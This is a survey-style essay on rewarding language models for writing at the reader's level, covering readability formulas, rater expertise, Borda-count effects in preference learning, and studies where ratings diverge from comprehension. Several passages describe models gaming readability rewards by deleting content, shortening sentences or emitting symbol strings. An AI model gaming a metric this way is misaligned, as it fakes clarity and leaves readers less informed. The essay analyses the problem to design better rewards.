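*RLDE* (2026), a system that learns to edit documents, bases 40% of its reward on Flesch Reading Ease, 35% on how predictable the text is and 25% on grammar. The paper warns that a system could delete text to raise readability. None of the three components measures whether an edit preserves the original meaning.

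*Right at My Level* (2026) replaces the formula with a score for vocabulary:

vocabulary score = content words at or below the target level / all content words

If a text has 40 content words and 6 are too hard, the score is 34/40, or 0.85. Splitting a sentence in two doesn't change it. Deleting the six hard words raises it to 1, but the system also has separate rewards for keeping the meaning and for coherence, so deletion can lower the total reward. This design works better for explaining something to a child than sentence length alone, although easy words can still express a hard idea.

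### Learning from answers sorted by grade

*Classroom AI* (Oh, Whang and colleagues, 2026) used readability formulas to choose training examples rather than as a reward. For each question, a language model wrote 54 answers, one for every combination of six reader levels and nine limits on sentence length. A vote among seven formulas then placed each answer in one of six grade bands. The researchers collected about 1.3 million question-and-answer pairs and trained a separate copy of GPT-4o-mini for each band.

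On real questions from Google searches, the share of answers that landed in the right band rose at every level:

| Target | Prompted GPT-4o-mini | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Grades 1–2 | 0.3% | 46.7% |
| Grades 3–4 | 5.4% | 61.9% |
| Grades 5–6 | 25.4% | 58.2% |
| Grades 7–9 | 49.9% | 58.7% |
| Grades 10–12 | 35.6% | 49.1% |
| College and adult | 18.0% | 33.5% |

The gain averaged 35.64 percentage points across all their tests. The trained models therefore answered at a much wider range of levels than prompting produced, a range that *ELI-Why* found lacking.

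However, Oh and colleagues used the same formulas to sort the training data and to grade the results. They held out an eighth formula, the Automated Readability Index, and the trained models generally did well on that too. But it uses characters per word and words per sentence, so it is hardly an independent check. Sorting by formula can also mislabel answers. One with college vocabulary but very short sentences might land in a lower band and become an example of how to write for children.

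The survey is better evidence. When people ranked six answers by difficulty, their rankings agreed with the intended order at a tau of 0.76, meaning they put about 88% of pairs in the right order. The participants were adults, mostly university students, so they were guessing what children would understand. Some said that a lower-elementary answer about computer networks was as clear as it could be, but that the idea itself was too hard for a child at that level. Oh and colleagues accept that their method doesn't fully address conceptual difficulty.

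They also report that the trained models kept nearly all of their accuracy. This doesn't necessarily contradict *REPQA*, because the two tests measure different things. Oh and colleagues had their models answer multiple-choice science questions, which shows whether a model has retained the facts. Qiu and colleagues tested whether the explanation contained the facts. A model could choose the right option and still leave the reason out of its answer to a child.

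Training on examples may lose less information than using a formula as a reward, because the model imitates existing answers, while reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores higher. Nobody has compared the two methods on the same questions, so it isn't clear how much this helps.

### Adding a formula to a learned reward

A readability formula could still help a reward model that adjusts its scores for a child's prompt, but not by enough. In the earlier example, the technical stroke answer still led by 0.7 after the prompt mentioned an 11-year-old. Suppose developers set a target of grade 6 and subtract 0.15 for each grade above it. The plain answer, at grade 7, loses 0.15 and the technical answer, at grade 14, loses 1.2, so the plain answer now leads by 0.35.

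But the technical answer can regain the higher score without using easier words. If its sentences average 20 words, halving their length lowers its grade by 3.9, to 10.1, and its penalty to about 0.6. Assuming the reward model's own score doesn't change, the technical answer then leads by 0.24. Training with this penalty would therefore reward a language model for shortening its sentences even if its words stayed just as hard.

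The trick would earn less reward under Dale-Chall, because the same cut lowers the score by only 0.5 points, or roughly one grade. If both answers started with the same grades, the plain one would still lead by 0.2. Cachola and colleagues recommend Dale-Chall and Coleman-Liau over Flesch-Kincaid, together with language models that can judge whether a text explains its terms.

The learned reward should penalize the crudest ways of gaming a readability formula. In *Language models in digital psychiatry* (Aich, Liu and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3 was asked to rewrite an article about ADHD at grade 6 but produced a long string of punctuation marks and symbols, which received a readability grade below the target. Any reasonable reward model should score that output far below a real explanation. A reward model is less likely to detect that a fluent answer about cholesterol omits several kinds of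 drug, so the reward would also need a check for the facts the reader needs.

Developers can limit the damage by ending the penalty once an answer is within about one grade level of its target, which removes the incentive to keep shortening sentences. They should leave the penalty out when the prompt gives no hint of the reader. For the neurologist, penalizing high grade levels does nothing useful, and rewarding them would only encourage long words.

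Keeping one measure out of the reward and tracking it during training would also help. If the Flesch-Kincaid grade falls while the share of unfamiliar words stays the same, the model is probably just writing shorter sentences. The Automated Readability Index wouldn't work as the separate measure, because shorter sentences lower it too.

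## When the person rating is not the intended reader

Instead of using formulas, developers can ask people which answer is easier to follow, but their judgments depend on how much they already know. In *Know Your Audience*, August, Lo and colleagues (2024) measured how ratings of the same material change with the reader's familiarity with the topic.

### Three versions of the same research

They picked ten research papers that people had discussed widely on Reddit's science forum and prepared summaries of each at three levels of complexity. The most complex version was lightly edited sentences from the paper. In the first study, a science writer wrote the two simpler versions, one for a college-educated adult and one for a high school student. In the second study, GPT-3 wrote them. In the third, GPT-3.5 rewrote the paper's sentences one at a time, with instructions to explain details instead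 of removing them.

The studies had 199, 191 and 203 participants, all from the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk. Each person read three summaries, one at each level, and after each one rated how easy it was to read, from 1 to 5. They also rated their familiarity with the topic, where 1 meant they had never heard of it and 5 meant they had written research papers on it.

The table gives the rating for the simplest version minus the rating for the most complex one:

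| Familiarity | Science writer | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5, keeping details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.49 | 1.65 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.32 | −0.08 |
| 4 | 0.61 | −0.05 | 0.20 |
| 5 | No ratings | 0.09 | −0.33 |

The largest difference, 1.645 points before rounding, comes from the least familiar readers of GPT-3's summaries. The most familiar readers in that study rated the two versions almost the same and didn't find the complex one easier, which suggests indifference rather than a preference for the complex version.

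Even the evidence for indifference is a bit weak. In the first study, only 26 of the 597 ratings came from people at level 4, too few to tell a difference of 0.61 from zero. The GPT-3 study has far more ratings from familiar readers, but 54 of its 573 came from people who said they had written research papers on the topic, compared with none in the first study and five in the third. It was also the only study that didn't require workers to have the site's "master" status, and the researchers removed more people for cheating or technical problems. A careless worker who gave high marks to everything, including their own familiarity with the topic, would look like an expert with no preference. However, August and colleagues had found comparable results from workers with and without master status in a pilot.

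### What the simple versions left out

August and colleagues also counted the separate pieces of information in the complex summaries and checked how many remained after simplification. GPT-3's simplest versions kept 42% and the science writer's kept 48%. The missing information was most often one of the paper's findings.

GPT-3.5's simplest versions kept 98%, but they averaged 1,005 words, compared with 259 for GPT-3's and 483 for the sentences from the papers. The least familiar readers still found them easier than the originals, but only by 0.36 points. Newcomers may therefore like a simple summary largely because it is short, and it is short because it omits things. The model and the prompt also changed between the studies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. Still, a reward model trained on newcomers' ratings could easily learn to favour responses that leave things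 out.

Newcomers are also badly placed to spot errors. Of the 120 passages GPT-3 wrote, 14 contained false information, and five of those reversed a finding. One passage linked video games to aggressive behaviour, though the paper had found no such effect. A researcher replaced these passages before anyone rated them. A developer who collects labels from newcomers would need a similar check.

Readers who knew the topic tended to skip parts of the simple versions. Each summary had five sections, which participants had to click to open. The most familiar readers skipped 0.68 more sections of the simplest version than of the most complex one in the first study, and 0.90 more in the second. This didn't happen in the third study, where moderately familiar readers skipped the most sections in the middle version. The section on the paper's limitations made up 25% of all skipped sections, not much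 more than the 20% expected if skips were spread evenly.

Familiar readers rated the versions similarly but, in two of the three studies, read less of the simple one. A preference label would not show how much they read.

### Pooling the choices of experts and novices

Here is an invented example of what happens when a developer mixes labels from both kinds of reader. Suppose 80% of the raters are experts, who choose the plain stroke answer 30% of the time, and 20% are novices, who choose it 90% of the time. The pooled share for the plain answer is

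0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.42

| Labels used in training | Share choosing the plain answer | Score gap (plain minus technical) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts only | 30% | −0.85 |
| Novices only | 90% | 2.20 |
| Pooled | 42% | −0.32 |

A reward model trained on the pooled labels scores the technical answer higher for everyone, including novices, who would reject it nine times out of ten. Novices would have to make up more than a third of the raters to reverse this.

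Naming the reader in the prompt doesn't solve the problem by itself. If the same raters label answers to the child's prompt, and the experts judge by their own taste, the reward model learns to prefer technical answers for the child too. It would even do well on a test set labeled by the same people.

The results from August and colleagues suggest a milder case, in which experts are indifferent and choose the plain answer half the time. The pooled share is then 58%, and the plain answer leads by 0.32, about a seventh of its lead on the novices' labels alone. A general preference for longer answers could easily cancel that lead. But experts who find both answers easy to read might still choose the technical one for its detail.

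### What the pooled score estimates

The theory behind this comes from *Distributional Preference Learning*, by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023). They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include raters' carelessness, their differing ideas of what the task is, and their expertise if nobody records it.

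They prove that Bradley-Terry training then ranks answers by Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the probability that it beats another answer, averaged over all the other answers and all raters. The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can give any answer any score, and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs of answers.

The Borda count picks the majority's choice when there are two answers, but it may not when there are three. In another invented example, 60% of raters are laypeople who rank a plain answer first, a mixed one second and a technical one last. The other 40% are clinicians who rank the mixed answer first, the technical one second and the plain one last.

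| Answer | Against plain | Against mixed | Against technical | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Mixed | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| Technical | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

The plain answer beats each of the others head to head, but the mixed one gets the highest score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of how machine learning combines people's preferences, lists this among the known failures of the Borda rule. If the developer had never collected the technical answer, the plain one would have scored highest. Which of two answers a reward model scores higher can therefore depend on what other answers the developer collected.

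The rule also gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn. If the laypeople dishonestly ranked the mixed answer last, its Borda count would drop to 40% and the plain answer would win.

A label also doesn't record how much the choice matters to the person making it. In the paper's example, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention it less, which helps the majority slightly and hurts the students who need the money.

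The stroke answers could work the same way. Suppose the technical answer is worth 1 point more to each expert and the plain one is worth 6 points more to each novice. With 80% experts, the plain answer is better by 0.4 points on average, but if everyone picks the answer worth more to them, the technical one wins 80% of the comparisons. The labels would be the same if the plain answer were worth only 0.1 points more to each novice. For this reason, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove, no method can always recover the correct average ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

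The learned ranking matches the average when hidden context acts like random noise that is independent and similar for every answer. Occasional carelessness might act this way, but expertise doesn't, because it makes the technical answer more valuable and the plain one less valuable at the same time.

### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should output a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. In the simpler of their two versions, it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and predicts

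P(A preferred to B) = Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)]

where Φ, like the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. A large σ means that people disagree about the answer.

On a single pair, a share of 42% could mean either a near tie or a sharp split among the raters. The difference appears over many pairs, because an answer that some people love and others hate will get mixed results even against answers that are much better or worse on average.

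To test the method, the researchers used a dataset in which some raters had judged how helpful the answers were and others how harmless. They trained on both sets of labels without recording which was which, then calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than from the spread within each answer. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone, but 0.53 for the mixture, so the method detected that something was missing from the data.

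They also tried judging each answer by the bottom 1% of its range of possible scores. The other version of the method gives a probability to each of several possible scores. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, this version favoured the harmful answer 32.1% of the time when it used the average score and 13.4% when it used the bottom 1%. Its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. An ordinary reward model favoured the harmful answer 25.1% of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 68.2%.

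This caution makes sense for safety but is less useful for audience fit. Suppose a technical answer is worth 2 points to an expert and −3 to a novice, while a mixed answer is worth 0.8 to both. If 80% of readers are experts, the technical answer has the higher average, 1.0. Judging by the bottom of the range would select the mixed answer for everybody, which is better for the novice but worse for the expert. A wide spread signals that readers disagree, but it doesn't show which readers want which answer.

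Pitis and colleagues make a similar objection. Without the context, even a perfect estimate of the spread can't show which answer is better in their reversed pairs, so they prefer to state or infer the context first. For audience fit, this means naming the reader and training on labels that reflect what that reader needs. Developers can get those labels from the readers themselves or from someone else judging on the readers' behalf.

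### Collecting preferences from the intended readers

*On the Ethical Considerations of Text Simplification* (2022) argues that researchers who present a system as serving a particular group should test it with that group. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Direct Preference Optimization*, Gao, Johnson and colleagues (2025) went further and trained on the target group's choices. They worked with 15 German-speaking adults with mild to moderate intellectual disabilities and four experts in text simplification.

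Three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters wrote simplified versions of sentences from Austrian news reports. People with a background in computational linguistics then selected two versions of each sentence, preferring pairs that simplified it in different ways. At least one reader and one expert judged each of 3,009 pairs by pressing a button labelled "I understand this text better". To keep the task short, the readers didn't see the original sentence. Two of the experts didn't see it either.

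To measure consistency, the researchers showed people some pairs twice. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level, ranged from −0.05 to 0.30 for the ten readers with enough data and from 0.38 to 0.76 for the experts. The readers also agreed with each other no more than chance would predict. They chose the left-hand text only 37% of the time, although the texts were assigned to sides at random, so position influenced many of their choices.

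The readers may still have had real preferences. Gao and colleagues report that they had trouble choosing in some pairs because the two texts were so similar or equally suitable. Comparing two texts is also harder than reading one, and these readers already find reading hard.

The researchers trained each language model with DPO, once on the readers' choices and once on the experts'. On new pairs, the models trained on readers' choices predicted which text the readers would prefer 44% to 52% of the time. Those trained on experts' choices predicted the experts' preferences about 61% of the time. Models trained only on the choices of the four most self-consistent readers predicted those readers' preferences 51% to 61% of the time, so noise in the labels was part of the reason for the low accuracy on readers' choices.

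Training on experts' choices also simplified the models' writing more than training on readers' choices did. The Vienna formula scores very easy German text at about 4 and very hard text at 15. One model's score fell from 6.5 to 4.0 after training on experts' choices, but only to 6.2 after training on readers' choices. The other two models showed the same pattern. Perhaps the experts reliably chose what looked simple and the readers cared about something else, but noise in the readers' labels would also have produced a small change.

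Finally, four readers and four experts compared the output of each trained model with its output before DPO, on 50 pairs per model. Each group judged only the models trained on its own choices. The table shows how often, on average, they preferred the output after DPO:

| Language model | Readers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| DiscoLeo-Llama | 44.5% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 | 39.5% | 50% |
| LeoLM-Mistral | 47% | 55% |

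Training on the readers' choices didn't help the readers, and three of the four mostly preferred the output from before training. Of the models trained on experts' choices, DiscoLeo-Llama improved significantly. LeoLM-Mistral did too, but only when the researchers left out one expert whose choices differed from the other experts'. The readers didn't judge the models trained on experts' choices, so it remains unknown whether experts can stand in for them.

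The closest evidence is a test of whether models trained on experts' choices could predict those of the four most consistent readers. The models were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The readers were inconsistent, with an average kappa of 0.17, so by a rough calculation even a model that always predicted each reader's usual preference would be right only 59% to 71% of the time. Still, the experts' choices seem to have contained little information about the readers' choices.

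Gao and colleagues suggest replacing comparisons with a simpler task, in which a reader marks one text at a time as good or bad. Readers could also mark the words they find difficult. *A Human-in/on-the-Loop Framework for Accessible Text Generation* (2026) describes an earlier study that did this with 25 older adults and 25 people with intellectual disabilities. Choices varied within each group too, and those of people with lower literacy varied more. Labels from the intended group therefore still combine the judgments of different readers, though from a narrower population.

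### Judging on a reader's behalf

Raters don't have to go by their own taste, though. A developer can tell them to choose the answer that would suit an 11-year-old, and an educated adult should be able to do that.

Some of the evidence supports this. In the first study by August and colleagues, the science writer wrote for imagined readers, and the people who knew least about each topic found the simplest version easiest, the middle one harder and the researchers' own sentences hardest. People's choices also matched 95% of the labels on the scenarios from Pitis and colleagues, although a language model, not the person in the scenario, supplied those labels.

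In both cases, the answers differ a great deal. When the differences are subtler, people judging for someone else often disagree with each other. In the study by Puech and colleagues, the two researchers who predicted students' preferences agreed on about 70% of pairs. The German study isn't a clear test of how experts judge for someone else, because the wording on the button was about which text they understood better themselves, although they also had separate written instructions.

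Experts may also keep applying their own standards even when they know what the reader finds difficult. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, Im and Färber (2026) gave scientists and engineers from other fields summaries of computer science papers, each paired with a version simplified by GPT-4o-mini. The readers found the simplified version easier to understand in 73 of 92 comparisons and highlighted the words they found difficult.

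Computer scientists, who could see the highlights, then edited the summaries for these readers. Their versions were harder to read by the Flesch-Kincaid formula, at grade 13.0 compared with 12.1 for GPT-4o-mini's. In one summary, GPT-4o-mini had changed "computational lexicon" to "computer-based dictionary" and "approximately" to "about", and the expert changed both back.

The editors were told to keep technical terms where accuracy required them, which may explain "lexicon", but "approximately" is harder to defend on those grounds. Im and Färber compared the edited versions with GPT-4o-mini's only by automatic measures, so we don't know which the readers would have preferred. Physicians who write rubrics for patients have the same difficulty setting aside what they know.

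Raters may also forget who the intended reader is. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tracked mouse movements to see what people looked at while choosing between two answers. The raters reread an answer in about half of the trials but rarely went back to the prompt, where words like "for an 11-year-old" would appear. They may have remembered the prompt, but a labelling tool could remove the doubt by showing the intended reader next to the answers.

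Judging for someone else therefore seems to work best when one answer is clearly wrong for the reader, such as the technical stroke answer for a child. It is less dependable when developers draw similar answers from a single model, because most of the training signal then comes from small differences. For those answers, developers could have the intended readers judge a sample of the pairs and check how often the raters agree with them.

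They could also ask each rater how familiar the topic is, as August and colleagues did with a single question, and give the answer to the reward model as an input. In the example with 80% experts, the model could then learn both the novices' 90% and the experts' 30%, and use the novices' figure when the prompt comes from a novice. This only works if the raters include people like the intended reader, and they usually don't include 11-year-olds.

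## Whether readers' ratings match what they understood

Even if a developer recruits the intended readers, an 11-year-old could rate an answer about strokes 5 out of 5 for clarity and still be unable to say why a burst blood vessel harms the brain. The rating measures only how clear the text seemed to the child. A comprehension test checks understanding with questions that have right answers. If ratings and test scores usually disagree, a reward model could predict readers' ratings perfectly and still favour texts that teach them less.

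Most of the evidence comes from health communication. Health literacy is the ability to find, understand and use health information. The average US adult has the health literacy of a 13- or 14-year-old, but over 95% of patient materials need at least a high school reading level, according to research cited in *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations* (Seo, Yook and colleagues, 2026).

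Researchers measure health literacy both by testing people and by asking them to rate themselves. Abukmail, Bakhit and colleagues (2023) used a test scored from 0 to 6 in *Effect of different visual presentations on the public’s comprehension of prognostic information*. In *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph*, Scalia, Schubbe and colleagues (2021) asked people how confident they were filling out medical forms, how often they needed help reading hospital materials, and how often they had trouble with written information. Someone who fills out forms confidently but wrongly could score well on those questions.

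### Similar ratings, different test scores

The most direct comparison of ratings and comprehension is in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025). The study used 50 biomedical abstracts, each with a plain language summary written by a person. GPT-4 wrote six more summaries of each abstract. One was written with no special aim, four were each written for a single quality (simplicity, informativeness, coherence or faithfulness), and the last was written for all four.

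The 150 readers were Mechanical Turk workers with no medical training or graduate-level biology. After reading a summary, each person answered three multiple-choice questions about the study's motivation, methods and results, and rated how understandable and well organised the summary was. The summary then disappeared, and they wrote down what they remembered. Finally, they compared the summary with the abstract and rated how informative and faithful it was and whether it added useful background.

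| Measure | Human summaries compared with GPT-4's |
|---|---|
| Readability formulas | Harder to read |
| Readers' ratings | About the same |
| Multiple-choice questions | More right answers |
| Written recall | No significant difference |

The only significant difference in ratings was that the GPT-4 summaries aimed at informativeness scored lower for background. The summaries aimed at simplicity got the lowest ratings for simplicity.

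The multiple-choice result has some weaknesses. The human summaries were the shortest, and readers could still see the text while answering, so the answers may have been easier to find in those summaries. Llama 3 wrote the questions and the researchers checked them, but they don't say which text it used. If it was the human summary, that version had an advantage. The recall result is hard to interpret because the score counts words shared with the summary, and a reader can repeat words without understanding them.

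### How a weak link can hide a real difference

Guo and colleagues also found that ratings predicted comprehension. The coefficients below show how much the share of correct answers rose when a rating was one standard deviation higher, after allowing for differences between readers and between abstracts.

| Rating | Stricter subset (459 responses) | All complete responses (1,346) |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.048 | 0.040 |
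| Background | 0.045 | 0.033 |
| Coherence | 0.040 | 0.033 |
| Informativeness | 0.039 | 0.026 |
| Simplicity | 0.037 | 0.034 |

All of these coefficients are statistically significant but small. With three questions, one more right answer raises the share of right answers by 0.33, about seven times the largest coefficient. The differences between the five ratings are too small to show which is best.

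The stricter subset holds about a quarter of the 1,750 responses collected. The researchers dropped incomplete responses, then those that failed an attention check and those in the fastest or slowest quarter. The time limits alone removed half of the complete responses, and may have removed careful readers too, since people who took longer tended to score better. But the coefficients are similar without these exclusions, so the link doesn't depend on them.

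Ratings can predict comprehension and still not differ between human and GPT-4 summaries. Suppose test scores have a standard deviation of 0.3. A coefficient of 0.045 then means a correlation of 0.15 between ratings and scores. If human summaries raise scores by 0.1, a third of a standard deviation, the expected rise in ratings is

0.15 × 0.33 = 0.05 standard deviations

With about 190 responses per version, the standard error of the difference between two versions is roughly 0.1 standard deviations. The gap in test scores would be easy to detect, but the gap in ratings would be too small to distinguish from noise. GPT-4's fluent style might also have raised its ratings enough to cancel a difference that small.

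For a reward model, the share of pairs in the right order matters more than the correlation. If ratings and test scores are both normally distributed with correlation ρ, that share is

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

With a correlation of 0.15, one reader's ratings would correctly order two summaries by comprehension 55% of the time, only slightly better than guessing. Averaging many readers' ratings removes some of the noise, but it doesn't help if they all overlook the same problem.

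The link between ratings and understanding may be even weaker in ordinary preference data. These readers gave their ratings after answering the questions, so they had some idea of how well they had understood the text. Someone who compares two chatbot answers usually hasn't had to use either.

The study also casts doubt on raters' own reports of how familiar they are with a topic. Only 21% of the self-described experts did well on the questions, compared with 53% of people new to the topic and 64% of those somewhat familiar with it. The researchers had excluded people with medical training, so some of the self-described experts probably weren't experts. A developer who gives a reward model each rater's familiarity would do better to measure it with a short quiz.

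### Confidence can rise without accuracy

A larger trial at Google compared simplified texts with the originals. Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, used 31 short texts from six subject areas. They report 4,563 participants, although their tables add up to 4,813. Each participant read texts from one subject in which they had no background and answered two questions about each. The researchers randomly assigned people to read the original, a version simplified by Gemini 1.5 Flash, or both. Half of the groups could look back at the text while answering.

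People who could look back at the text answered 44.3% of questions correctly with the original and 48.2% with the simplified version. Each question had five options, so guessing would average 20%. People who couldn't look back did worse overall, but simplification helped them by about the same amount.

Simplification also made people more confident in their answers, by 0.24 points on a five-point scale, and they found the task easier, by 0.33 points. The results by subject show where confidence and accuracy diverged:

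| Subject | Change in accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | +14.6 points | Rose |
| Finance | +5.5 points | Rose |
| Aerospace and computing | +3.8 points | No significant rise |
| Law | +3.5 points | Rose |
| Biology | No gain reported | Rose |
| Literature and philosophy | No gain reported | Rose |

In two subject areas, biology and literature/philosophy, readers of the simplified texts were more confident in their answers, without a reported gain in accuracy. Biology had only eight questions, so the trial could have missed a modest gain there. Still, the researchers conclude that a rise in confidence isn't a good proxy for comprehension, and a reward model trained on confidence would favour simplification in both areas.

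The largest improvement, 38 points, was on a question about what happens to the lungs in a disease that combines scarring with emphysema. The original uses the phrase "gas exchange is impaired". The simplified version states that the lungs can't exchange gases properly, and also explains emphysema and fibrosis. The simplified version is longer, so simplifying didn't require leaving things out.

These results don't contradict those of Guo and colleagues. The Google trial compared a model's simplification with the original text, while Guo and colleagues compared a model's summary with one written by a person for the public. A model's version can be easier to understand than a scientific paper but harder to understand than a good writer's version. Both studies used models that are now well out of date, so the gap between people and models may have changed.

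### Liking a display of risk and understanding it

Doctors can present a risk in words, in a bar graph or in an icon array, which is a grid of small figures with the affected people coloured in. Several trials have measured both how well people understand these formats and which they like.

Abukmail and colleagues ran one trial about ear infections in children, with 417 people in the analysis, and another about tennis elbow, with 433. Each person received the information as text, a bar graph, a line graph or an icon array, and answered six questions. Then the researchers showed them all four formats and asked for a ranking.

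| | Ear infections | Tennis elbow |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with text only, out of 6 | 3.71 | 3.74 |
| Average score with an icon array, out of 6 | 4.25 | 4.23 |
| Ranked the icon array first, after using it | 30.9% | 40.5% |
| Ranked the icon array first, after using another format | 7.8% | 7.1% |

The icon array had the highest average score in both trials. When the researchers adjusted for age, education and health literacy, its lead over text fell to about 0.4 points and didn't meet their threshold for significance. But two separate trials gave almost the same difference, so I suspect there is a small real benefit.

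Overall, only 14% of people in the first trial and 16% in the second ranked the icon array first. The bar graph was the favourite in both. People tended to favour whichever format they had used, and this effect was by far the largest for the icon array. People who had used it were at least four times as likely to rank it first as people who hadn't. Preferences given at a glance, which make up most of the preference data for reward models, can therefore differ greatly from preferences given after use.

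Scalia and colleagues tested the same two formats, icon arrays and bar graphs, for showing the risk of stroke and death after treatment for a blocked neck artery. With the icon array, 61% of people answered all three questions correctly, which counted as high understanding, compared with 59% with the bar graph. Yet 66% preferred the bar graph, and most of them said it was easier to read and understand.

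Readers' skill mattered much more than the format. The researchers tested numeracy (understanding numbers and percentages) and graph literacy (understanding graphs). They counted people as highly skilled only if they got every answer right.

| Numeracy and graph literacy | High understanding, icon array | High understanding, bar graph |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 45% |
| High | 82% | 73% |

The less skilled group did slightly better with the bar graph and the more skilled group with the icon array, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. People who preferred the bar graph were more likely to understand the information, whichever format they had used. So a preference can indicate something about the reader without showing which format works better.

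Preference and comprehension sometimes agree. *Graph literacy matters* studied people eligible for Medicaid, the US health programme for people with low incomes, and found that average comprehension was highest with tables (1.91 out of 3), followed by bar graphs (1.85) and icon arrays (1.80). Most people preferred tables or bar graphs. A reward model trained on those preferences would have learned roughly the right order, although the differences in comprehension were tiny.

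### What the systematic reviews found

*Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients* (van de Water, van Kleef and colleagues, 2020) is the broadest review here. It covers 28 studies and analyses accurate interpretation, subjective understanding and preference separately, without estimating how well preference predicts comprehension. The studies differed too much for the reviewers to draw many firm conclusions.

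Some individual studies had differing results, however. In a study by Hagerty and colleagues, cancer patients preferred words and numbers to graphs and said they were easier to understand. In one by Davis and colleagues, people interpreted survival figures less accurately from text than from graphs. The two studies used different groups and materials, and the reviewers rated the Davis study as low quality. In a stronger study by Hamstra and colleagues, accuracy did not differ significantly between icon arrays, bar charts and pie charts with the same labels, but fewer people wanted the icon array or expected to understand it better.

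*Effect of different visual presentations on the comprehension of prognostic information*, another systematic review, found that displays with less information were generally easier to understand. Readers may therefore have good reason to like short answers, as long as the answers keep the information they need.

Readers can also find words clear and still take away the wrong number. Carey, Herrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring health literacy and preferences for risk communication among medical oncology patients*, found that more than half of patients took a "very good" chance of remission to mean more than 80%, more than 90% or even 100%. Between 28% and 30% preferred information in words alone. A doctor who meant 70% could leave many of these patients satisfied with the explanation but wrong about their chances. Numbers don't guarantee understanding either, as between 17% and 65%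 of patients understood them, depending on the format.

### When a study measures only perceived understanding

Many studies of AI-written health information collect only ratings. Seo and colleagues had GPT-4o simplify manufacturers' explanations of two digital therapeutics (software treatments), one for insomnia and one for nicotine dependence. In each experiment, they randomly assigned 500 people in Korea to read the original or the simplified text. Participants rated their own understanding from 0 to 4 before and after reading.

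| Treatment | Original text | Simplified text |
|---|---|---|
| Insomnia | 1.34 to 1.38 | 1.29 to 1.61 |
| Nicotine dependence | 1.32 to 1.35 | 1.30 to 1.55 |

The simplified texts clearly made people feel better informed. Some of that improvement may be due to layout, because the simplified versions had clearer paragraphs and emphasised the key points, while the originals were plain text. The researchers didn't test anyone's knowledge, and they acknowledge that further studies need to. After the Google trial, it would be unwise to assume that knowledge rose as well.

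Sheldon, Wadodkar and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models and artificial intelligence*, found the same gap when they reviewed seven studies of AI-written or AI-simplified clinic letters. Only two measured patients' responses, and neither used an objective test to compare AI and human letters. In one, by Cork and Hopcroft, every patient representative preferred the simplified letter, and ratings for understanding the diagnosis rose from 2.61 to 4.41. The estimated reading age fell by only about a year, from 17 to 16. The letters may have improved in ways that the reading-age formula doesn't measure, or the readers may have understood less than they thought. Asking readers a few questions about the diagnosis and treatment plan would have helped to show which.

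### Reward models and what actually helps

In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested reward models against people's results. They gave 126 people maths and trivia questions, with two step-by-step plans for solving each. People chose the plan they thought would help more, then received one of the two at random, so the researchers could compare results with and without the preferred plan.

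A plan can look good merely because skilled people happened to use it. To correct for this, the researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing:

P(right answer) = sigmoid[γ(θ − β)]

Here θ is the person's skill, β is the question's difficulty when paired with that plan, and γ is how sharply success depends on skill. The analysis also included the time taken for right answers. The plan with the lower β was more helpful.

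| Predictor | Picked the more helpful maths plan | Picked the more helpful trivia plan |
|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Six reward models, range | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |
| Success of a GPT-4o agent using the plan | 57.3% | 62.7% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

Skywork's reward model agreed with users' preferences on 66.7% of the maths pairs and 66.3% of the trivia pairs, but picked the more helpful plan in only 51.3% and 53.3% of them. Learning what people like had barely helped it identify what helps them. People did about as well with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had preferred, so differences in personal taste don't explain the result.

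Each subject had 150 pairs, so most of these figures are statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. Each plan was also used only about seven times, so the measure of helpfulness is noisy and even a perfect predictor would score below 100%. The gap between predicting preference and predicting helpfulness is probably real, but these percentages likely understate how well preferences would match a more precise measure of helpfulness.

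Surface features explain part of the gap. The researchers predicted each outcome from the number of steps, words per step, overlap with the question's wording, variety of vocabulary and Flesch readability. These features accounted for 37% of the variation in models' preferences on maths and 58% on trivia, but for 5% or less of the variation in helpfulness. For one trivia question about the director Andrew Stanton, users preferred a plan that told them to find his "biggest box office hit" over one that told them to find his major films, but the livelier wording led several people to search for the wrong thing.

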